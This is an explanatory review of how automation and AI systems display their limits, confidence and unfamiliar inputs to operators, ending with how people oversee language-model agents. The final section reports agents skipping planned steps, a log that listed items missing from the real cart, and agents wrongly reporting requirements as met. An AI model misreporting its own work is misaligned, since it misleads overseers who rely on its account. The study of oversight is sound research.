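Seppelt and Lee suggested that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but their first experiment compared the display with no display. In *Keeping the driver in the loop*, Seppelt and Lee (2019) ran two experiments with 48 drivers, first comparing continuous information about how close the cruise control was to its limits with separate warnings. Drivers given continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better.

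The second experiment compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of the two, which worked best. Seppelt had already argued for continuous feedback through both senses in a 2009 dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*.

Sound is especially important if the driver is looking at something else. In *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles*, Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) had 60 drivers answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself for most of a 40-minute trip. Occasionally the car lost track of the lane markings and drifted towards the shoulder. One group got only a takeover request, a red steering wheel with a spoken warning or a tone, when the car had almost left its lane. A second group also had a confidence bar that dropped from full to medium five seconds before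 the request. For a third group, a chime accompanied the drop.

Drivers who had the bar, with or without the chime, looked up sooner after the request than drivers who had only the request. A silent bar is of little use to someone who is reading a trivia question, and the group that had one did not take over significantly faster than the group with the request alone. The group with the chime took over significantly faster than both other groups.

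The bar had only three levels, although Gaspar and colleagues called it continuous. It therefore worked more like an early warning than like the cruise-control shape, which moved all the time and could show a driver how quickly the margin was shrinking.

Drivers with the bar reported trusting the car less and feeling less comfortable using it. Their lower trust may have been reasonable, since the car failed eight times in 40 minutes, but a manufacturer might be reluctant to install a display that makes its car feel less reliable.

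### False warnings, missed warnings and lead time

The bar in this experiment was deliberately imperfect. It dropped to medium before six failures, but also four times when nothing went wrong, so 40% of the drops were false warnings. Two more failures came with no drop and no takeover request. Only one of the 60 drivers took over in time both times. In about half of the cases, drivers looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane.

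A warning also has to come early enough. The operator must notice it, look up, understand the situation and act, and the action must then have time to work. If the margin is shrinking steadily, the time left is

time to the limit = remaining margin / rate at which the margin is shrinking

Designers should time the warning by how long the system has before it reaches its limit, rather than set it at a fixed level of force. The autopilot in the earlier icing example can apply up to 10 units of force. Suppose the pilot needs three minutes to fly clear of the ice. If the force is rising by half a unit per minute, a warning at 8 units leaves four minutes, which is enough. If it is rising by 2 units per minute, the same warning leaves only one minute. To give the pilot three minutes in both cases, the system would have to warn at 8.5 units in the first and at 4 in the second.

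Earlier warnings are more often false because conditions have more time to improve. Suppose the force reaches 4 units and is rising fast on 100 flights, but reaches the limit on only 30 of them. A warning at 4 units would be false on 70 flights. If only 40 of the 100 flights reach 8 units, warning at 8 units instead would cut the false warnings to 10, but give the pilot one minute's notice instead of three.

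Designers can reduce this problem by asking less of the pilot when a warning is early. A soft chime at 4 units might mean only that the pilot should look at the force gauge, which wastes a few seconds if the force then levels off. The instruction to leave the icing can come later, when it is more likely to be right, but it must still leave the pilot three minutes to get out. If the force rises too fast for this, the designer has to choose between false warnings and late ones.

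One advantage of a continuous gauge is that the pilot can see the margin narrow and recover without getting a false warning. No gauge gives much lead time for a sudden failure, though, such as when mud covers a sensor that had been working perfectly.

### Can the robot do the whole task?

Many tasks have no single physical limit. A hospital robot carrying blood samples to a laboratory may have plenty of battery and still arrive too late because of crowded corridors, a slow lift or a poor choice of route. *Factorized machine self-confidence* (FaMSeC) is a method that calculates a set of scores to estimate whether such a system can do its task. Earlier researchers had used "machine self-confidence" for values that designers assigned by hand.

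The method applies mainly to software that plans with a *Markov decision process*. This model lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and a numerical reward for each result. An algorithm called a *solver* searches the model for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide the assessment into five factors:

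- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the goals in the software match what the supervisor wants. The hospital may care more about keeping the samples cool than about speed.
- **Model and data validity:** whether the model's predictions match what the robot observes.
- **Solver quality:** whether the solver can find a good enough policy with the time and computing power it has.
- **Expected outcome:** whether following the policy is likely to produce acceptable results.
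- **Past experience:** how this robot, or others like it, have done on similar tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for calculating solver quality and expected outcome. The other three are harder to calculate. For instance, the researchers know of no technique that can check whether a model represents everything the user cares about.

### From simulated deliveries to a score

To assess the expected outcome, the software first needs a standard, z*, the worst result the supervisor would accept. It then simulates the task many times with its model and policy, and records the result of each run, z. Finally, it compares how far the good runs exceed the standard with how far the bad runs fall short:

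UPM = average of (z − z*), counting runs below the standard as 0

LPM = average of (z* − z), counting runs above the standard as 0

outcome score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

UPM and LPM stand for upper and lower partial moment. The score is 1 if every run beats the standard, −1 if every run misses it, and 0 if the gains and shortfalls balance. The full formula has a setting for how steeply the score changes around 0, which this version keeps at its simplest value.

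In this invented example, the hospital robot has to deliver its samples within 30 minutes, and z is the number of minutes to spare.

| What happens in the simulation | Runs out of 100 | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|
| The route is clear | 70 | 10 |
| The lift is slow | 20 | 5 |
| A corridor is blocked | 10 | −20 |

If arriving exactly on time is acceptable, z* is 0. Then

UPM = (70 × 10 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 8

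LPM = (10 × 20) / 100 = 2

outcome score = (8 − 2) / (8 + 2) = 0.6

The supervisor can find the edge of what the robot can do by making the standard stricter. If the samples must arrive with 5 minutes to spare, the score drops to 0.17. At 6 minutes, it drops to 0. At 10 minutes, it is −1 because no run delivers the samples with more than 10 minutes to spare.

A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of success; in the example, 90% of the runs arrive on time. The score would also be 0.6 if half of the runs arrived 16 minutes early and the other half 4 minutes late. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different sets of outcomes can have the same score. When only success or failure matters, they recommend comparing the number of good and bad runs and ignoring the size of the gains and shortfalls. That version gives 0.8 for the robot in the table and 0 for the one that is late half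 the time.

The last step is to put the score into words. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, suggest labels that run from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". The designer has to choose where each label begins and which version of the score to use. Most people will read "highly likely" as describing the chance of success, so the version based on counting runs suits these labels better.

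### A hard task or a poor plan?

A low outcome score may mean that the task is too difficult, or only that the solver has not found a good plan. Israelsen and colleagues show this with a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. On one map, the truck's prospects were good when the solver had finished its search, but every simulated run fell below the standard when the solver had not finished. The supervisor should cancel the delivery if the map is too difficult, but give the solver more time if it has not yet found a good plan.

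The solver-quality score helps distinguish the two. It compares the results expected from the robot's own solver with those of a slower, more thorough one. The thorough solver would take too long to run on every new task, so engineers run it in advance on many examples and train a second model to predict how well it would do on others. Scores run from 0, when the robot's solver is much worse, to 2, when it is much better, and a score of 1 means the two are about equally good.

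This score can also show when software has moved outside its performance envelope. A solver that looked nine moves ahead was very capable on a road network with 13 intersections. On a network with 45, solvers that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than one that looked 25 ahead. The truck had not changed, so a supervisor who had seen it succeed on the small network would have had little reason to expect trouble on the large one.

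### Reassessing only when something unexpected happens

A score calculated before departure can soon go out of date. The robot could recalculate it at every step, but each calculation requires simulating the rest of the task many times. With 1,000 simulations of a 50-step task, recalculating at every step would take about 1.3 million simulated steps. Calculating the score once at the start and twice along the way would take at most 150,000.

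Conlon and colleagues therefore recalculate only when observations diverge from the model's predictions. Before the task, the software stores the model's prediction for each step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using the *surprise index*, the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. A low value means the observation was very unexpected.

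Suppose the hospital robot's model predicts how many trolleys will be in view at the next corner, with a 70% probability of none, 20% of one, 7% of two, 2% of three and 1% of four. If the robot detects one trolley, the less likely results add up to 10%, so the index is 0.10. If it detects two, the index is 0.03. Conlon and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05, so detecting two trolleys would make the software run new simulations from the robot's current position and report a new score, but detecting one would not.

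This also limits interruptions, because the supervisor gets a report only after a reassessment. Some reports will still be unnecessary, because unlikely results sometimes happen by chance even if the model is perfect. In the trolley example, the robot will detect two or more trolleys at one corner in ten and send a new report each time. A designer could filter out most of the unnecessary reports by alerting the supervisor only when the new score changes the label, for example from "likely" to "unlikely".

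Conlon and colleagues tested the method in simulation, without human supervisors. A robot chose which of three places to deliver cargo to, and craters and dust zones along the way could damage the robot or disrupt its sensors. When these hazards moved after the robot had set out, it made significantly more deliveries with event-triggered reassessment than with a single assessment at the start. The two methods did equally well when the hazards did not move. In a second test, the score fell when hazards appeared and rose when they disappeared.

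### Do the scores help supervisors?

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a study with 255 people recruited online. Each person supervised 40 doughnut deliveries and decided only whether to send the truck. They earned more for successful deliveries, paid a heavy penalty if a gang caught a truck they had sent, and paid a light one for cancelling. Some saw a verbal rating of the expected outcome, some saw a rating of solver quality, some saw both and some saw neither.

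The ratings greatly improved people's total scores. They had a weaker positive effect on trust and almost none on the time people took to decide. People who saw both ratings did best.

A rating might help just by making people stop and think, even if the rating is meaningless. To rule this out, a later study in the same research programme compared calculated reports with random ones. Israelsen and colleagues describe its findings as similar to the first study's. Another study used a physical robot whose successes and failures had visible consequences, and its results were also similar. According to Conlon and colleagues, reports given before a navigation task brought people's view of the robot closer to what it could do, which improved their decisions.

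These results are more encouraging than those from most displays of confidence in single recommendations. One likely reason is that the supervisors could cancel a delivery with little loss, without having to work out a better route themselves. The rating also drew on thousands of simulations, so it gave them information they could not easily get from the map. A supervisor who has to take over a difficult task, instead of cancelling it, may benefit less.

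### Confidently wrong

The method's main weakness is that the scores come from the robot's own model of the world. If the hospital has started locking one corridor at night but the model still treats it as open, the robot will get through in every simulation. Its outcome score may then be 1 even though it cannot reach the laboratory by that route. Running more simulations will not correct the score, because they all use the same model.

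The surprise index offers some protection, but only after the robot has observed something the model did not predict. The robot may discover the locked door with 25 minutes left, or with 2. The index also covers only the quantities the designer chose to monitor. If the software counts trolleys and people but does not measure the samples' temperature, the samples can spoil without affecting the index.

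The experiment by Conlon and colleagues was only a limited test of this weakness. The robot's model copied the simulated world, including its rules of movement, and only the model's information about hazards could be out of date. A real robot's model may also be wrong about how the robot moves or what counts as a hazard.

Israelsen and colleagues recognise that a robot can be overconfident in this way, and recommend comparing its predictions with what happens. One measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. If a robot predicts a 90% chance of success for each of ten deliveries but completes only six, its Brier score is

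(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If a robot with the same record predicted 60% each time, it would score 0.24. It would be no better at delivering samples, but its supervisor would have a more accurate idea of what to expect.

This test can expose an overconfident model only if the deliveries include conditions the model gets wrong. A robot tested only by day could have an excellent Brier score and still predict success on the first night someone locks the corridor. Catching that error before the robot leaves requires a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a current list of locked doors.

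## What can a display do when the system does not know it is failing?

The hospital robot's score was wrong because its model did not include locked doors. Engineers can inspect that kind of model and add them. This is harder with a model that learned from data, such as a neural network, because it has no explicit list of what it covers. It can also give a high confidence score for something its training never covered.

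### How a model can be confident about something new

Suppose a ship's camera software has learned to tell fishing boats from ferries. In its training data, the fishing boats were 10 to 20 metres long and the ferries 60 to 120 metres. To keep this invented example simple, the software uses only length:

log-odds of "ferry" = (length in metres − 40) / 10

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and higher log-odds mean a higher probability. The software gives a 60-metre vessel log-odds of 2 for being a ferry, which is 88% confidence. It gives a 300-metre container ship log-odds of 26 for being a ferry, which is more than 99.99% confidence.

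The software has only two possible answers, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The figure measures how much better "ferry" fits than "fishing boat", so it can be very high when neither fits. It also keeps rising as vessels get longer, far beyond the lengths in the training data. Neural networks that sort inputs into categories use many more features, but they often end with the same kind of calculation. An "other" category helps only if the developers can supply good examples of what else might appear.

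Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, similarly argue that a confidence score is an output of the model's calculations and does not mean the model has any account of why it might be wrong. A confidence display on the bridge would show "99%" beside the container ship, and an officer might expect the ship to turn as quickly as a ferry.

People do not reliably compensate when an AI system fails to detect its own errors. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on an AI more when the inputs were unlike its training data, although it performed worse on them.

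### Checking whether the input is familiar

An independent monitor can warn the operator without relying on the model's confidence. It measures how far an input is from the model's training data. Researchers call an input that is too far away *out-of-distribution*.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI that learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays of adults. The monitor measures two features of each image. In the training images, chest width averaged 30 cm with a standard deviation of 2.5, and brightness averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The monitor expresses each new measurement as a number of standard deviations from the average, then combines the two:

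distance = √(width difference² + brightness difference²)

If the features are independent and normally distributed, 95% of the training images have a distance below 2.45, so the designer sets the warning threshold there.

| New X-ray | Chest width | Brightness | Distance | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-sized adult | 32.5 cm | 90 | 1.41 | No |
| Child | 20 cm | 105 | 4.03 | Yes |
| Very large adult, clear image | 37.5 cm | 100 | 3.00 | Yes |
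| Adult with a lung disease missing from the training data | 31.25 cm | 100 | 0.50 | No |

The child's chest is 10 cm, or 4 standard deviations, narrower than average, and the image is half a standard deviation brighter, so the distance is √(16 + 0.25) = 4.03.

The AI may handle the very large adult correctly, which would make that warning false. The monitor misses the unfamiliar disease because the disease changes neither width nor brightness. Real monitors use many more features but can still make both kinds of mistake.

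If the hospital X-rays 1,000 adults and 10 children, a limit that includes 95% of familiar images will produce about 50 false warnings. Even if the monitor detects nine of the children, only 9 of its 59 warnings, or 15%, will be genuine. Raising the limit to 3.03, which includes 99% of familiar images, would cut the false warnings to about 10 and remove the one for the very large adult, but the monitor would then miss more of the older children, whose chests are closer to adult size.

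*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) converts such a measurement into a score from 0 to 100. Inputs inside the 95% limit score from 90 to 100, and those outside it score lower. The paper calls this a "confidence score", but "familiarity score" would be clearer. A doctor could take a confidence score of 97 to mean a 97% chance that the diagnosis is right, when it means only that the image resembles the training images.

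Another option is to send unfamiliar cases to a person automatically. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes this for a system in which a learned model assigns each case to a person or an algorithm. That model's choices also become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor sends those cases to the person before the model makes a choice.

### What doctors made of the warnings

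In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed mock-ups of a pneumonia aid to four radiologists and four other physicians. One kind of alert marked images that differed from the training data; the examples were X-rays that looked like children's.

Only one radiologist wanted this alert, but all four of the other physicians did. Four of the eight doctors said it led them to disregard the AI's suggestion. One called it "more of a nuisance than anything", and another had to reread it several times to understand it. Radensky and colleagues thought the other physicians liked the alerts more because they relied more on the AI.

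A follow-up with 33 radiologists found that alerts for very high and very low confidence did not improve accuracy. It did not test the alert for unfamiliar images, so it does not show whether that alert improves diagnoses. Radensky and colleagues also describe an experiment by Suresh and colleagues (2020) in which some people received information about a model's training data. When the image was abnormal, these people were less likely than the others to follow wrong recommendations, but they were no more accurate.

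As with low-confidence advice, such a warning is useful only if the person then does better than the system. Some recent evidence suggests that people may. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did better when images had atypical features or unrelated artefacts. A monitor has a good chance of detecting images with such features or artefacts.

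A monitor can also check the operating conditions instead of the input. On the morning of the regatta, the collision-avoidance system might be tracking 6 vessels while the ship's radar shows 46 echoes. A display showing both numbers would reveal the problem without any statistics, because the radar, unlike the collision-avoidance system, does not depend on the boats' transponders. No such comparison was possible at Roselawn because no instrument measured droplet size.

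### Describing known weaknesses

If developers have already found where a system fails, they can tell its operators. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people had AI support for a task that changed as they worked. Some learned beforehand about a specific weakness of the AI, and others did not.

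People who knew about the weakness performed better, particularly when the AI made a mistake, and after working with it they trusted it as much as the others did. This is encouraging because extra information mostly failed to help people catch errors in the vehicle experiments. However, Rieger and colleagues already knew about the weakness they described. The experiments do not show whether the same people would have noticed a different failure, and a specific warning could even draw attention away from one.

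A briefing on a system's weaknesses works when the operator can remember them. If there are hundreds, software can look up the relevant one for each case. Behzad and colleagues trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right on 80% of new cases. They then trained a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the data, to predict whether the first model would be right or wrong.

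The full tree had 517 nodes, too many to show. Each path through it ended in a group of similar people, so the display gave only the model's accuracy for that group (for example, "82.5%") and its overall accuracy of 80%.

The experiment had 272 participants, who each judged 40 cases and learned after every one whether they were right. Participants without AI were right in 78.0% of cases on average. The average was 79.0% for those who saw only the model's predictions, 79.6% for those who also knew its overall accuracy, 81.5% for those who saw its accuracy for similar people, and 82.5% for those who saw its ordinary confidence score. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, by about one or two cases in 40.

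The model was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these 8 so that the displayed figure was suitably low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. The next table shows how each figure changed the odds that people followed the prediction, compared with people who saw only the prediction.

| Model's prediction | With accuracy for similar people | With confidence score |
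|---|---|---|
| Right | +123% | +106% |
| Wrong, low figure | −45% | −39% |
| Wrong, high figure | +88% | +179% |

Both figures helped people reject the errors that the figures flagged, but made people more likely to accept the errors that the figures did not flag. Across all eight errors, neither figure significantly changed how often people followed wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy again came mostly from people accepting correct predictions. The decision tree may have misled people less than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

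The tree found errors with an accuracy of only 66%. This may be partly because it learned from the same cases as the model it was judging. The model was right on 90% of those cases but only 80% of new ones, so many of the mistakes the model makes in use had no counterpart in the tree's training data. Developers could try training the tree on cases the model has not seen, but it still could not learn about a kind of person missing from both sets.

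### Warning that the system makes mistakes

A display can warn that the AI may be wrong without listing its specific weaknesses. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings using an invented disease. Participants decided whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, always those with the same 60-to-40 split. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI's advice.

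In the first experiment, with 175 students, error rates varied with the wording of the warning. Students who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples the AI got wrong. The rate was 20% among students who read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those who read neither statement. Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

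The other two experiments used a general statement that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. This table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample on which the AI was wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| | Warned | Not warned | Warned, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI on | 17% | 30% | – |
| Second experiment, AI off | 14% | 28% | – |
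| Third experiment, AI on | 32% | 35% | 4% |
| Third experiment, AI off | 15% | 24% | 6% |

The warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. People without the AI were wrong on only 4% of these samples, so people with it were deferring to the AI on judgements they could easily have made themselves.

Vicente and Matute conclude that in the third experiment the warning still protected people after the AI was turned off. People who had received the warning no longer did significantly worse than those who had never used the AI, while people who had used the AI without the warning still did. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, so the protection is uncertain.

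In the third experiment, more than 80% of people in both AI groups said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, so failure to notice the errors doesn't explain these results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which tested language-model advice on 400 people, similarly concludes that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The three measures it tested, including a permanent disclaimer, all reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

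Like a confidence figure that never changes, a general warning gives the operator no reason to check one recommendation rather than another.

### Practising on the system's failures

People find it hard to predict where an AI will fail, even after doing the same task themselves. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played a game in which they landed a spaceship. They then watched the first part of recorded landings, some flown by a person and others by an AI, and predicted which would succeed.

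When students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 66% of the person's failures but only 54% of the AI's, where guessing would give 50%. They thought they had predicted both equally well. The AI often came down outside the landing area and slid sideways into it, while people tended to steady the ship above the target first. The students' own experience of the game was therefore less useful for predicting the AI's failures. They also got no feedback on their predictions, so they couldn't learn from them.

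A training method from MIT provides that feedback. MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* describes software by Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag that selects examples showing when a person should and should not rely on an AI. They presented the work in 2022 and tested it on questions about short passages of text. Participants chose whether to answer a question themselves or let the AI answer, before seeing the AI's answer.

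In training, participants tried a question and then saw the correct answer and the words the AI had relied on. They then saw two contrasting examples that helped show when the AI was right or wrong, such as a question about fruit that it got wrong and one about geology that it got right. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words, such as "the AI is bad at questions about flowers", and could consult it later.

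Nearly half of the trained participants wrote accurate rules. They got 63% of the later questions right, compared with 54% for trained participants whose rules were inaccurate and 57% for untrained participants who could see the AI's answers. Overall, the trained participants did about as well as the untrained ones.

The 63% figure may overstate the benefit of learning the right rule, because people who wrote accurate rules may also have been better readers. Some participants did not follow their own rules, and the researchers could not explain why. Today's language models are far better at such questions, so developers may need to run many more tests to find enough failures to teach.

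Feedback may also determine whether explanations are useful. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. In studies that showed explanations without this feedback, people working with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the result was also consistent with no benefit.

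No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The result is still consistent with the idea that people need to find out when an explanation has misled them. General instruction about AI is a poor substitute for that feedback. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

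### When a wrong explanation comes with right advice

People also learn from a system as they use it, and they can learn something false even when its advice is correct. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Each group got either no help, the AI's advice alone, advice with correct explanations, or advice with incorrect ones.

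Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect explanations made people worse at classifying buildings, both with the AI and later by themselves. People's descriptions of how to do the task also contained faulty reasoning. The researchers call this a misinformation effect. They chose a task that most people don't know how to do, so experts might be harder to mislead.

Checking only whether a system's advice is right would miss the harm done by wrong explanations. Suppose a collision-avoidance system correctly recommends a turn to starboard but cites the wrong navigation rule. The ship passes safely, but a new officer learns a false rule and is less able to catch the error the next time the system fails. Designers should therefore test explanations separately from recommendations, and leave out any explanations that fail.

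### Commenting on the operator's plan

With a *critiquing system*, the operator makes a plan first, and the software then flags any problems it finds. On the ship, the officer might enter a turn of 20 degrees to starboard, and the display might show a warning that the turn would pass too close to the ferry. If the software has missed the fishing boat, the display won't warn of that boat, but the officer has already looked at the water to make the plan.

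The case for this approach rests partly on evidence that ready-made plans can do harm. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had airline pilots reroute simulated flights around bad weather with different versions of a planning tool. One version let pilots sketch their own routes and see the consequences, while another could propose a complete route. When the proposed route was poor, pilots who received it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had worked out their own.

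Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested critiquing with blood-bank technologists, who identify antibodies in patients' blood before transfusions. The technologists worked through each case on a screen, and the software commented when a step looked mistaken. They made fewer wrong identifications than technologists who worked without the comments. Both tools followed rules that experts had written, so the results may not carry over fully to learned models, whose comments could be wrong in less predictable ways.

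Newer experiments support parts of the idea. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people got better at following the AI's correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones when it asked them questions. Showing the AI's confidence also helped, but asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. HospiMedica reports a suggestion that users commit to an initial hypothesis first.

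Operators may take a system's silence as approval. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a finding. On those 14, radiologists working without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those using it. The AI in that test was not a critiquing system, but an officer who gets no comment on a turn might likewise stop looking. The display could reduce this risk by listing what the software checked, such as "6 vessels, water depth, right of way", instead of showing a green tick.

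Critiquing also takes more of the operator's time than accepting a recommendation, and the system comments only after the operator has made a plan. It suits a voyage plan or a diagnosis better than a turn the officer has to begin within 20 seconds.

### Failures nobody has listed

Suppose the developers of the collision-avoidance system never thought of regattas. Neither their list of known weaknesses nor their training cases would include crowds of sailing boats without transponders. The general warning would still apply, but the officer could not learn from it where to look. If someone recorded what went wrong at the first regatta, the list and the training cases could help at the second.

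Comparing the number of radar echoes with the number of tracked vessels could reveal the problem the first time it occurs. Nobody has to foresee a regatta, because a fishing fleet or a broken receiver would produce the same mismatch. But the comparison catches only failures that make the two counts differ. If one vessel's transponder sent the wrong position, the counts could still match. An ecological display that shows radar and transponder positions together could expose that error, as in the Delft experiment.

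Critiquing can also protect against a failure nobody foresaw, if the officer can see the boats and has time to plan around them. At night or in fog, the officer might miss them too, and the software would then produce no critique. The radar comparison would still work in the dark, so a ship using both methods would have some protection when either one failed.

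## How should the work of language-model agents be displayed?

People who supervise language-model agents often lack an independent check like the ship's radar, because much of what they see is the agent's own account of its work.

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code. The operator gives it a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans and carries out the steps. Its *trace* is the record of its reasoning steps, actions and tool results.

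### What is new about agents

The decision aid in the vehicle experiments could show its whole calculation on one screen, but agents leave much longer records. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents and found a median of 59 actions per session. Agents that run for hours or days can take hundreds of actions.

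Much of an agent's trace is free text, which the operator has to read because it has no scale on which to mark a limit. The drone's battery bar can mark one because flight time and battery life are measured in the same unit.

Several agents may also work on one task. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log of their 90 messages ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

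The plan can also change during the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents skipped an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code later when an agent had departed further from its plan. A display that warned of every departure would therefore raise many false alarms.

### What the usual displays leave out

Most products combine several of these displays.

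| Display | What it shows | What the operator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Every action and tool result, in order | The few entries that matter |
| Step summary | A sentence or two about each group of actions | Small mistakes and guesses within a step |
| Plan view | The planned steps and the agent's progress | Whether the agent did each step properly |
| Activity feed | The latest actions of one or more agents | How the actions add up over several hours |
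| Approval request | One action that needs permission | The earlier steps that led to it |

An operator could approve 20 actions that each look harmless but together do damage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, the company began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control.

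An operator supervising several agents first has to find the one that needs attention. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) describes a dashboard for developers with three views: the whole system and its recurring problems, each agent and its problems, and the individual trace. This form of progressive disclosure depends on the top view containing a sign of the problem. Another language model evaluates the traces, so an error it misses may never appear in the top view.

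### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and can run code.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, which shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the participant and agent together failed on 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes.

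The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant believed the log.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions. A *citation* summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family did not want guest passes. The researchers prepared all three by hand from real runs with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

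| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the agent's answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct judgements overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest. Each format came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants' comments help explain why the flowchart did poorly. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart can show sensible steps without showing that the agent did one of them badly.

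In the third study, the researchers tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, which was current at the time.

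Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface (37 of 48) and 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48). The counts in the first two rows of this table are not in the article but follow from its published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
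| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster but did not find more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, as in most of the vehicle experiments. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident that the answer was right.

The sample is too small to rule out either a useful gain or a loss in accuracy. The estimated effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The interval for time to find errors also included zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excluded it (0.01 to 1.88).

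The green ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People would probably take less trouble in everyday use.

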